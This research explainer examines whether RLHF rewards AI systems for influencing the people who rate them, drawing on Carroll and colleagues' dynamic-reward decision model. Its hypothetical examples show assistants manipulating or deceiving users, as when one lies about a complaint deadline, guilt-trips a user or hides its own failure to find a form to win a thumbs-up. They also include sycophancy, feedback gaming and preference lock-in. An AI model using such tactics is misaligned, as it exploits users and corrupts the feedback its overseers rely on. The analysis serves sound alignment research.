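# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback reward AI systems for influencing people?

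## Reinforcement learning from human feedback and the claim about influence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as tact or clarity. Most readers can choose the better of two replies, and enough of those choices give a computer something to optimise. The method took its modern form in 2017, when Paul Christiano and co-authors trained agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of play. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and it became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022.

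Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats people's judgments as a fixed target. But a reply can persuade or flatter its reader, or leave them with a false belief, and the reader may then rate it more highly than they otherwise would have. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argued that many forms of RLHF resemble objectives that reward an AI system for influencing people.

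### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that has learned to predict text. On its own, such a model continues a passage and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gave the right name, then continued with fragments of web text about treaties and calendar years. Developers therefore fine-tune the model on example instructions with good answers, so that it replies as an assistant would. The fine-tuned model is called the initial policy, and it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x.

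Next, the policy generates two or more responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the one they prefer. OpenAI used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the pattern for later ones. In some interfaces, raters also mark how strong their preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a winner and a loser. The label records only that a rater judged one response better than the other, and both may be wrong.

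Developers then fit a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. Under that formula, the probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

where e is the constant 2.718. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores counts, and adding ten to every score would change nothing.

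Lambert's book gives two replies to someone panicking about a presentation the next day. One briskly tells them to stop overthinking, and the other sympathises and suggests a single practice run. Suppose a reward model scores the sympathetic reply 1.8 and the brisk one 0.6. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the sympathetic reply with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or about 77% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 about 95%.

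The last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The policy generates responses to a set of prompts (31,000 in InstructGPT's case), the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgment, so a policy that chases its score without restraint can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. To limit this, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. They look for the policy π that maximises

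E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

Here E is an average over prompts x from the training set and responses y that the policy π generates. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before this stage of training. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over π's responses of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly this difference is penalized.

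This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy produced the two replies about the presentation equally often, then with β at 1 the best policy would choose the warm reply over the brisk one 77% of the time, in line with the raters. With β at 0.5, the weaker penalty would let it choose the warm reply 92% of the time, more often than the raters did.

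In the standard set-up, one prompt and one response make up the whole episode. The response does not determine the next prompt, and nothing that happens later in a conversation adds to the reward.

Several widely used methods change part of this pipeline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Thumbs-up training replaces the comparison with a rating of good or bad for a single response. Best-of-N selection does not change the policy. It generates N responses to a prompt at the time of use and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model.

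### RLHF in 2026

RLHF once dominated the training that follows text prediction, but it is now one stage among several. In the November 2026 revision of the book, Lambert divides that training into supervised fine-tuning, preference training (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic process checks whether a mathematical answer or a piece of code is right. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists a further kind for open-ended tasks, in which a language model scores each response against a written rubric. Leading developers run many rounds of training and do not publish their full recipes. RLHF mainly affects an answer's tone, its format and how well it fits preferences that people find hard to state. Developers have little besides raters' approval to judge these qualities by.

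Human judgment can enter RLHF less directly than the name suggests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, includes an RLHF stage that uses reinforcement learning rather than DPO so that the reward applies to responses the policy has just generated. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, but the training doesn't use its preference labels. An openly available reward model scores every response, with a deduction for length, and no person rates responses while the policy trains.

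Cost is one reason to use AI judgments instead of human ones. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. The leading companies do not disclose how they mix the two, but Lambert reports that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Annotators and users

Ratings come from annotators and users. Annotators are paid workers who follow written guidelines and usually judge from outside the conversation. Users judge replies in their own conversations, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two drafts, as ChatGPT has sometimes asked them to do. Some companies train on these choices, and others use them only to compare models. In Anthropic's early data collection, however, paid annotators held the conversation themselves and chose between two replies. Lambert records an open question,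 inspired by the researcher John Schulman, of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses. The worry is sycophancy, since people who judge answers to their own questions may favour answers that agree with them.

Who does the rating matters a great deal for a claim about influence, because the reward depends only on the rater's state of mind. Suppose confident wording leads annotators to overrate a wrong medical answer. The annotators move on to the next item, the policy becomes more confident in tone, and a user who never rated anything acts on the answer. Carroll and colleagues note that feedback from third parties creates a direct incentive to influence the annotator. This may correspond to an incentive to influence the person in the conversation, a point they leave to later work. When users do the rating, the person whose mind changes also gives the reward, and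 the change can carry over from one conversation to the next.

### What Carroll and colleagues claimed

Most alignment methods, including RLHF, assume that a person's preferences form one fixed reward function, which a system can learn and then maximise. Practitioners know that this is a simplification. Lambert writes that human preferences drift constantly, and lists how repetitive labelling shifts a labeller's own preferences among the field's open questions. Carroll and colleagues reject the assumption and replace the fixed function with a dynamic-reward process (DR-MDP), a decision model in which the system's actions can change a person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their evaluations. Because this state can change, a developer has to decide whether to use the person's evaluation from before, during or after the interaction.

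In their opening example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant does that and goes along with her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although this outcome might have horrified her when she made the original request.

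Carroll and colleagues first argue that recommender systems which maximise clicks over time have an objective of this troubling kind, since changing a user's tastes can raise later clicks. They then extend the point to other methods, "such as many variants of RLHF", which they call "most similar to DR-MDP objectives with similarly undesirable properties". The paper contains a theorem about influence, but it concerns an idealised decision model with two possible reward functions and a sufficiently long horizon, and does not mention RLHF.

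An appendix matches particular training methods to particular objectives, using an argument that Carroll and colleagues describe as informal. The argument relies on three simplifying assumptions: the system's observations reveal the rater's cognitive state, different people's states change in the same way under the same treatment, and training covers the range of people and situations that the system will meet. They concede that some of this is unrealistic, especially for third-party annotators. If the assumptions fail, the learned reward becomes a blend of many people's judgments in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues expect that such a blend would still favour some undesirable influence, because nobody designed it to strike the right balance. This is reasonable, but they do not prove it.

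The claim raises three separate questions: whether the match holds, whether the influence that training rewards is undesirable, and whether trained models act on the incentive.

How well the claim about influence fits RLHF depends on the form of RLHF, who rates the responses, and what counts as one step of the interaction. When a policy trains against a finished reward model, as in *Rufus-Air*, there is no rater to persuade during the run. Training can then reward influence on raters only indirectly, and only if earlier responses swayed the raters who compared them and the reward model learned to score that kind of response highly.

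Even if RLHF met the technical definition of an influence incentive, that would not show that the influence is harmful, because the definition is neutral. An objective has an influence incentive when every optimal policy makes the person's reward function evolve differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. A good tutor influences students in this sense. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and name educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems whose main value may lie in changing people. Showing that RLHF rewards manipulation would require a further argument about which changes are illegitimate.

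An incentive to influence people may not show up in a trained system's behaviour. The incentive is a property of the objective and describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to its starting point, and the objectives to which Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF have no such penalty. If the reference policy would almost never produce a certain manipulative response, that response needs a very large advantage in reward before it becomes common. Carroll and colleagues report no training experiments. They cite sycophancy in language models as a documented behaviour consistent with their analysis, but this is weak evidence, because a rater who already liked agreement would reward sycophancy without having changed.

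## Decision models in which a person's rewards can change

A model must track the person as well as the task to distinguish a rater who has always liked agreement from one whom a chatbot has taught to like it. Reinforcement learning normally uses the Markov decision process (MDP), which does not track the person. Carroll and colleagues extended the MDP to build a model that does.

An MDP has four parts. S is the set of situations, or states, that can arise, and A is the set of actions open to the system. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function R(s, a, s′) attaches a number to that step. The system's task is to find a policy π that makes the expected total reward over a horizon of H steps as large as possible:

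E_π[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], for t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

The system's actions cannot change the reward function R. This is harmless in chess, because the rules fix what counts as winning. But when the rewards represent what a person wants, keeping R fixed means assuming that the person's preferences are fixed, an assumption that Carroll and colleagues reject.

A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. The addition, Θ, is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in, and each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together, so a single action can change the world, the person or both. Each reward function scores every possible step, including steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, someone who is sober in the afternoon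 can have firm views about what friends should let them do when drunk in the evening.

Informally, R_θ is whatever the best available reward-learning technique would produce if a developer applied it to the person in state θ. These techniques pick up appetites and beliefs as well as settled preferences. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will give a low rating to an offer of breakfast, and someone with a false belief may give a low rating to a true answer. Carroll and colleagues think that neither appetites nor beliefs should generally count as part of a person's reward function, but existing techniques cannot separate them from preferences, so in practice they do. "Influence" is therefore broad in this model. An assistant that changes how a person rates later answers by telling them an accurate fact has changed θ, just as it might have by flattering them.

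### Influence relative to doing nothing

A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total reward when every step is scored with R_θ, even when the person is in a different state. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state that the person could reach. The developer then has to decide which states' reward functions to use. Formally, this means choosing a utility function U(ξ), where ξ is the full record of situations, cognitive states and actions in one interaction.

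People also change when an AI system does nothing, so a definition of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, π_noop, which takes a "no operation" action at every step. Under that policy, each course the person's cognitive state could take has some probability. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities, and an objective has an influence incentive only if every optimal policy influences the person.

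The word "every" makes this definition narrow in one respect, since there is no incentive if two policies tie for the highest score and one of them leaves the person's natural course alone. The definition is also broad, because the system need not gain anything from changing the person. Suppose an objective rewards only random behaviour, which happens to unsettle the person. Every optimal policy then changes the person, so the objective has an influence incentive, although the change itself earns nothing. This case would not count under an earlier test by Tom Everitt and co-authors, which is whether the system could score differently if it could set the person's rewards independently. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader test because successful optimisation changes the person either way.

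Inaction is easy to picture for an app that sends reminders, but harder for a recommender system, which has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat recommending ordinary news as inaction and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Chatbots raise the same difficulty because a user who asks a question will react to silence as well as to an answer.

### Whose judgment to add up

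Let Rₜ(θ) stand for R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), the score that a person in cognitive state θ would give to step t. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θₜ when the system acts at step t, and θ_H once the interaction is over. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including some they designed to limit influence. Four of the eight differ only in which θ they use in Rₜ(θ) and how many steps they include.

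| Objective | Quantity to maximise, in expectation | Intuition behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ Rₜ(θₜ) | The person living through a moment is the one entitled to judge it |
| Final reward | Σₜ Rₜ(θ_H) | People judge best in hindsight, after refining their wants |
| Initial reward | Σₜ Rₜ(θ₀) | A system has no reason to change a person if the change cannot affect its score |
| Myopic reward | Rₜ(θₜ), for the next step only | A system that ignores the future cannot plan to profit from a changed person |

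When the horizon is one step, the real-time, initial and myopic rewards are the same, because they all use the person's state before the system acts. Final reward is different because it uses the person's state after the action.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the main example of Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can either show conspiracy content to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob has two cognitive states, natural and influenced. Showing him the content puts him in the influenced state for the next step, and doing nothing puts him in the natural one. His scores depend on his state:

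| | Showing the content | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Influenced Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even if he stops being one. No policy is best for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system maximises real-time reward. The first showing gets a reward of −100, because Bob scores it in his natural state. Each later showing gets 100, because Bob has changed by then.

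| Horizon | Showing the content at every step | Doing nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

Mixed policies do worse. For instance, waiting once and then showing the content twice earns 10 − 100 + 100 = 10 over three steps. So the best policy leaves Bob alone at horizons 1 and 2, but turns him into a conspiracy theorist at horizon 3. Each further step widens the gap by 90 points. The theorem on long horizons generalises this pattern.

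The switching point depends on the scores. If natural Bob scored the content at −1,000, the system would leave him alone up to horizon 12 and convert him from horizon 13. Carroll and colleagues did not measure the scores in their examples, but chose ones that a person might plausibly report if asked. They offer the examples as proof that each objective can fail, and leave tests on real human data for later.

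Under final reward, a single step is enough to make influencing Bob the higher-scoring choice. If the system shows the content, influenced Bob judges the interaction and gives it 100. If the system does nothing, natural Bob judges it and gives it 10. Natural Bob's −100 is never counted. Real-time reward includes Bob's objection when the system overrides it, whereas final reward ignores the views of all earlier states. Carroll and colleagues therefore expect final reward to restrain influence even less.

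Myopic reward protects natural Bob, since 10 is better than −100, but it doesn't protect a Bob who has already become a conspiracy theorist. His next score is 100 if the content continues and −100 if it stops, so the best myopic policy is to continue it.

### Lock-in under initial reward

Initial reward avoids influencing Bob only if he starts out natural. Each showing then scores −100, so the best policy is to do nothing. If he starts out influenced, each showing scores 100, and the best policy is to keep him that way. There may also be a small chance that Bob returns to his natural state on his own. He would then give the content −100 again, but the system would still use his initial scores, so its best action would be to influence him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, a term they adapted from "value lock-in", which writers on the long-term future apply to whole societies.

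Lock-in could matter for therapy chatbots, for example. Suppose a developer learns a reward model from Charlie's preferences when he first signs up, then trains the chatbot on simulated conversations to maximise that model's score over the long run. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at the outset, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Updating the reward model periodically would not necessarily help, because the chatbot may already have kept Charlie's preferences from changing, and he may ask for the same kind of responses.

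A system can also lock in someone's preferences without saying anything to them. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which a robot and a person make soup together. The person can put onions into pots or deliver finished dishes, and doing either job makes them like it more. Their preference for placing onions is a number θ between 0 and 1, which moves halfway towards 1 each time they place an onion and halfway towards 0 each time they deliver a dish.

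Suppose a player who cares only about dishes (θ = 0) is about to drop an onion into a pot in passing, to help the team. That one onion would raise θ to ½, and the player might then prefer to spend more time on onions and less on dishes. This would lower the total reward by the player's initial standard, so a robot that maximises initial reward has an incentive to block the way to the pot. A robot that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates instead, because each dish needs three onions, which gives a player who has learned to enjoy onions three chances for enjoyment per dish instead of one.

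### Influence away from the starting preferences

Optimizing initial reward can cause lock-in, but it can also push people away from what they first wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He does not pursue poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would be averse to that life.

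The initial reward objective evaluates every step by the scores the man gives while he is ambitious. The best policy therefore gets him to become a poet and endlessly encourages him to remain one. As a poet he scores each further step at −10, but those scores don't count toward the objective, so the best policy would be the same even if they were −10,000.

In this case the assistant gains nothing from the change in the man's preferences itself, but the change comes with the life he most wanted. The intuition behind initial reward fails here because ignoring later changes removes only the direct reward for causing them. An incentive to influence a person remains whenever the outcome that person wants comes with a change in them.

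The best policy for the poet differs under the other objectives. Under real-time reward, it leaves him alone if the interaction is long enough. Under myopic reward, it pushes him into poetry, because he approves of the next step and the unhappiness comes after it. Under final reward, it encourages him at every step except the last. He then returns to his ambitious state and, looking back, approves of his life as a poet.

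A less plausible example from the same paper quantifies the effect. A man always drinks one unit of water a day less than his target. His target is two units, so he drinks one, and he scores this situation at −1. An assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. This outcome scores 0 by his original standard, because he now drinks the two units he wanted, but −5 by his new standard, because he misses his new target and is anxious. Maximising initial reward therefore favours making him anxious.

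### When both selves prefer inaction

Carroll and colleagues describe a person in different cognitive states as different selves. Bob's two selves disagree, so any policy has to override one of them. The researchers also constructed a case in which two selves agree and a policy that maximizes real-time reward overrides both. The person in this case has two states, ordinary and elevated. Influencing the person puts them in the elevated state for the next step, and doing nothing puts them in the ordinary one.

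| | Influencing the person | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self | 0 | 5 |
| Elevated self | 20 | 25 |

Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, so the case is normatively unambiguous. Over three steps that start in the ordinary state, inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. If the system instead influences the person twice and then does nothing, it earns 0 from the ordinary self, then 20 and 25 from the elevated self, for a total of 45. At each influencing step, the system gives up 5 points to put the person in a state where every score is 20 points higher.

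Maximising final reward also leads to influence here, but at a different time. The best policy does nothing for two steps and influences the person at the last one. The person's elevated self then judges all three steps, for a total of 25 + 25 + 20 = 70. Under both initial and myopic reward, the best policy is to do nothing at every step.

All of this depends on whether the elevated self's 25 and the ordinary self's 5 measure the same thing. A defender of real-time reward could argue that they do. If the scores are correct, a system that moves the person into the elevated state makes them better off, but the same reasoning implies that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist.

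Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence assumes that a person's good over time is the sum of how good each moment is, and that one scale can measure the scores of different selves. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Carroll and colleagues accept the first, which their own objectives also use, and take no side on the second. Even if a common scale existed, a developer would need accurate reward learning to place each self on it, and they doubt that current techniques are accurate enough. Where the selves agree, Carroll and colleagues would respect the person's autonomy and do what both selves want.

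A sceptic can argue, on the contrary, that if the scores of different selves are not comparable, then comparing 45 with 15 means nothing, and the example shows only that someone chose the units badly. This objection has some force, because reward models learn only differences in score. If raters compared the two actions within each state, the results would show that inaction scores 5 points higher in both, but not that one state's scores are 20 points above the other's. Subtracting 20 from both of the elevated self's scores would leave all these comparisons unchanged, but the influencing policy would then earn 0 + 0 + 5 = 5, against 15 for inaction, and the incentive to influence would disappear.

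Carroll and colleagues answer that maximising real-time reward already means adding up the scores of different selves, which treats them as comparable whether or not anyone has a good reason to. If the scores are not comparable, developers should not use that objective. This reply is a sound defence of their claim about objectives, but it does not show that rewards learned from comparisons contain gaps like the 20 points in the example. The problem is easier to see with clicks, which have a common unit. A user may click more on everything in one mood than in another, so a system that maximises clicks over time gains by bringing on that mood, even if the user would rather it did not.

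Another possible fix is to let natural Bob object more strongly. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his penalty should grow with the time he would spend as one. Over ten steps, a penalty of 801 would protect him, because showing the content throughout would earn −801 + 900 = 99, against 100 for doing nothing. But influenced Bob can respond by raising his score for the content from 100 to 101, which brings the total for influence to 108. Natural Bob must then raise his penalty again, and the escalation never ends. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. A defender of real-time reward would also have to ensure that it does not happen.

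### Why adding θ to the state does not settle the question

A person's cognitive state, θ, is a fact about the world, so an ordinary MDP could include it in the state. A single reward function could then depend on the enlarged state (s, θ) and stay fixed as θ changes, so a new model may seem unnecessary.

Carroll and colleagues accept that a developer can enlarge the model this way, but not that doing so resolves anything. A step begins with the person in θₜ and ends with them in θₜ₊₁. The single reward function has to assign the step one number, so someone has to decide which cognitive state determines it. The most natural choice is θₜ, but this is the same as real-time reward, which still leads to Bob being converted at horizon 3. If the enlarged model does not require that choice, the developer still has to pick an objective, as in a DR-MDP.

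The enlarged model also makes it harder to express what natural Bob thinks of the content that influenced Bob sees, though it naturally represents what influenced Bob thinks of it. Yet people do have views on whether they would want someone to manipulate them into contentment. Carroll and colleagues consider these views potentially important, and the notation R_θ is meant to record them.

They also prove, more generally, that for any utility function U(ξ), there is an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. The proof puts the entire history of the interaction into the state, sets every reward to zero except the last, and makes the last reward equal to U(ξ). A developer can therefore use an MDP to express any answer to the question of whose judgment should count, but must choose the answer first.

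Developers could avoid the choice by appealing to a person's "true" reward function, if they could find one. They might try to infer it from the person's biased and inconsistent feedback, but earlier research has shown that learning people's biases is impossible in general. Alternatively, the person could give feedback while fully informed, impartial and calm, but nobody reaches that ideal state. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that a single true reward function exists.

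In the DR-MDP, R_θ scores situations and actions but not changes from one cognitive state to another. Bob can therefore object to a change in himself only by giving a low score to the action that causes it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting reward functions score such changes directly might better capture which influence a person considers legitimate.

A very different case can have exactly the same states, transitions and scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would side with natural Bob but with energised Diana. An objective that depends only on the states, transitions and scores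 has to treat the two cases alike, so those people would think it gets one of them wrong.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the argument relies partly on an incomplete description. A fuller one might include the fact that the conspiracy content is false, or that Diana had asked for a trainer who would push her. They doubt that developers could collect all the relevant information for an assistant that must work in many settings. Even in Diana's case, people could dispute the right answer, because she may have good reasons for wanting the trainer to leave her alone.

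## What counts as manipulation, and what would show that a reward causes it

Many people distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by how the system changes the person and whether the person would accept the change. Words such as "persuasion" and "manipulation" mark these distinctions, but researchers use them in conflicting ways.

Erin, a hypothetical user, has a washing machine that broke down a month after she bought it. The shop refuses to refund her, so she asks an AI assistant to help her write a complaint. By the end of the conversation she has decided not to complain, and she clicks thumbs-up. The assistant could have talked her out of it in several ways.

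| Term | Meaning | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Changing how a person's cognitive state develops, compared with doing nothing | Leaves Erin calmer than she would have been without the conversation |
| Persuasion | Changing someone's mind openly, with reasons they can assess | Explains, correctly, that the manufacturer's guarantee will get her a new machine faster than a complaint would |
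| Deception | Causing a false belief that serves the system's objective | Tells her that the deadline for complaints has passed, when she has two months left |
| Manipulation | Steering someone by getting around their judgement (philosophers dispute the exact definition) | Dwells on the trouble a complaint could cause a junior shop worker, until Erin feels too guilty to go on |
| Sycophancy | Endorsing a user's stated or implied view even when it is false or unwise | Agrees when Erin says she is probably making a fuss over nothing |
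| Feedback gaming | Obtaining good ratings by means the rater would reject if fully informed | Cannot find the complaint form, and talks her out of complaining so that she doesn't notice |

A single reply can fit several of these terms. The lie about the deadline influences and deceives Erin, and it is feedback gaming because she would withdraw her thumbs-up if she learned the true date. Manipulation doesn't require a lie, since it might be true that the shop worker would get into trouble. Persuasion can be bad advice if the assistant gives its reasons openly but has misread the guarantee. Sycophancy doesn't have to change anyone, since Erin may have half given up before the conversation began.

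### Four criteria and a dispute about covertness

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger drew on earlier work to identify four criteria for manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change a person when doing so would help it score well. Erin's assistant has one if her guilt makes a thumbs-up more likely. A recommender system may have one to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. The incentive is small when a system's outputs barely affect anyone. But because its rewards usually depend on what people do, a system that can change them easily will often have an incentive to do so.

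In this usage, a system can have intent without having a humanlike mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which examines the Act's ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques, asks whether people can understand the system as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. An assistant that mentions the shop worker whenever a complaint looks likely to end in a poor rating is behaving as if it had a plan, whereas one that does so in one conversation out of a thousand may have done so by chance.

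Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger proposed that a system manipulates someone if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change them, intentionally and covertly. Covertness is the extent to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. The definition does not require harm, which means that the change leaves the person worse off. Making Erin feel guilty might spare her a complaint that was bound to fail, but the assistant would still have manipulated her.

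Many writers think manipulation is essentially covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* calls this "hidden influence" view the most influential in the field. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, adopts a version of this view in which an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective the user cannot see.

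The philosopher Robert Noggle argued instead in 1996 that people act manipulatively when they try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator thinks they should be. This does not require concealment. Erin might see that the assistant is trying to make her feel guilty and give in anyway. That would not be manipulation on the hidden-influence view, but it would be on Noggle's, provided the assistant considers her guilt unwarranted.

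That proviso is hard to apply to a language model, which may have no view about how guilty Erin ought to feel. The covertness criterion is too broad, because few users know how training shaped an assistant's tone, so almost every reply is covert to some degree, including a good explanation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Research on RLHF needs a criterion that does not depend on knowing a model's private opinions. The most practical candidate is whether the affected person would endorse the change once they knew about it.

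### Influence incentives without manipulation, and the reverse

The formal influence incentive cannot replace that criterion. Suppose developers reward an AI tutor for its students' marks at the end of a course, and students who understand algebra come to want harder problems. Every optimal policy teaches algebra and so changes what the students would rate highly. The objective therefore has an influence incentive, even though the tutor has not manipulated anyone.

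Manipulation can also occur without an influence incentive. Suppose an objective gives the same top score for guilt-tripping Erin and for handing her a blank form, which leaves her views to develop as they would have anyway. One of the optimal policies does not influence her, so the objective has no influence incentive. Training could still produce a model that guilt-trips her. A model may even manipulate people when its objective discourages manipulation, because it learned guilt-tripping from the text it was first trained to predict and later training has not yet removed the behavior.

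### Causal influence diagrams

Another line of research defines incentives in terms of cause and effect. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, represented an AI system and its surroundings as a diagram. One node stands for the system's decision, another for its utility (the quantity it maximises), and the rest for other facts that matter. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The simplest diagram for Erin's assistant is:

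reply → Erin's mood → rating

Everitt and colleagues showed how to use the arrows to work out which facts a system could have an incentive to observe and which it could have an incentive to control. Designers could use this method to check whether a program that sorts job applications would gain from using an applicant's ethnicity, or whether a learning agent would gain from taking over its own reward mechanism.

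Their definition of an incentive to control was too broad. A system had such an incentive if being free to set a variable to any value would let it score higher. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) pointed out that this includes values the system has no way to bring about. For example, the assistant would get better ratings if Erin's washing machine had never broken, but nothing it writes can fix the machine.

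In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt and co-authors used a narrower notion, the instrumental control incentive, which considers only changes that the system's own decisions can cause. Let U be the utility, X a variable, and X_d the value that X would take if the system made decision d. The system has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some decision d for which

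E_π*[U, with X set to X_d] ≠ E_π*[U]

The test is whether the expected score would change if the system's decision stayed the same but X took the value that another decision would have given it. Suppose the best policy for Erin's assistant is to send a soothing reply, after which 90% of users in her position click thumbs-up. Suppose also that only 50% would click thumbs-up if they received the same reply but were in the mood that a blank form would have left them in. The score depends on the users' mood, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on that mood.

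Such an incentive can arise only where the arrows lead from the decision to the variable and then to the utility. If an annotator outside the conversation gives the rating, the arrows lead from the reply to the annotator's judgement and then to the reward, and no arrow leads from Erin's mood to the reward. The assistant may still change her mood, but only as a side effect.

An objective can create an influence incentive without creating an instrumental control incentive. The objective that rewards random behaviour creates an influence incentive, but it creates no instrumental control incentive because the person's state does not affect the score.

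The converse also fails. In the Bob example under final reward with a single step, raising natural Bob's score for doing nothing from 10 to 200 makes doing nothing the best policy, because 200 is more than the 100 that influenced Bob would give the content. That policy matches the inaction baseline, so there is no influence incentive. But if Bob's state switched to the influenced one while the system still did nothing, the score would fall from 200 to −100. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive on Bob's state, in this case to keep it as it is.

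A diagram gives the right answer only if its arrows match real causes. *Agent Incentives* includes pairs of diagrams that predict the same probabilities under every policy but disagree about incentives. A soothing reply might raise Erin's rating by improving her mood. Alternatively, she might simply give higher ratings to friendly wording, while her mood improves as a by-product:

Erin's mood ← reply → rating

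If each reply always produces the same mood, no amount of data on replies, moods and ratings can distinguish the two explanations. Researchers would have to change the mood while keeping the reply the same.

### Four links between a reward and manipulation

To show that a reward causes manipulation, researchers need evidence that the output changes the rater's state or verdict, that this change raises the reward, that training selects the output for that reason, and that the rater would not endorse the change if informed. Each of these four claims requires a different kind of study.

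To find out whether the assistant changes people, researchers need a comparison group that never uses it. They could recruit people with a real grievance and randomly give half the assistant and the other half a blank complaint form. Afterwards, both groups would say whether they still planned to complain and rate the same sample replies. If the assistant's users rated the replies differently, the assistant would have changed what they reward. Its good scores would probably reflect tastes people already had if the ratings were the same.

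*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and co-authors in which AI agents pursuing hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. This is evidence that such agents can change people's beliefs, but not that training on ratings produces such agents.

Developers who use a reward model can test separately whether the change raises the reward, by scoring matched pairs of replies. For example, two replies to Erin could give the same advice at the same length, with only one mentioning the shop worker's troubles. If the reward model scores that reply higher, training will push the policy towards it. If it scores that reply the same or lower, it does not favour this tactic, at least on the pairs tested.

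An audit cannot show why raters liked the mention of the shop worker. The mention may have made them feel guilty, or they may have valued the concern for a worker. Researchers could ask the same raters to compare the same two replies a week later, when any guilt would probably have faded. If the preference disappeared, guilt would be the more likely explanation.

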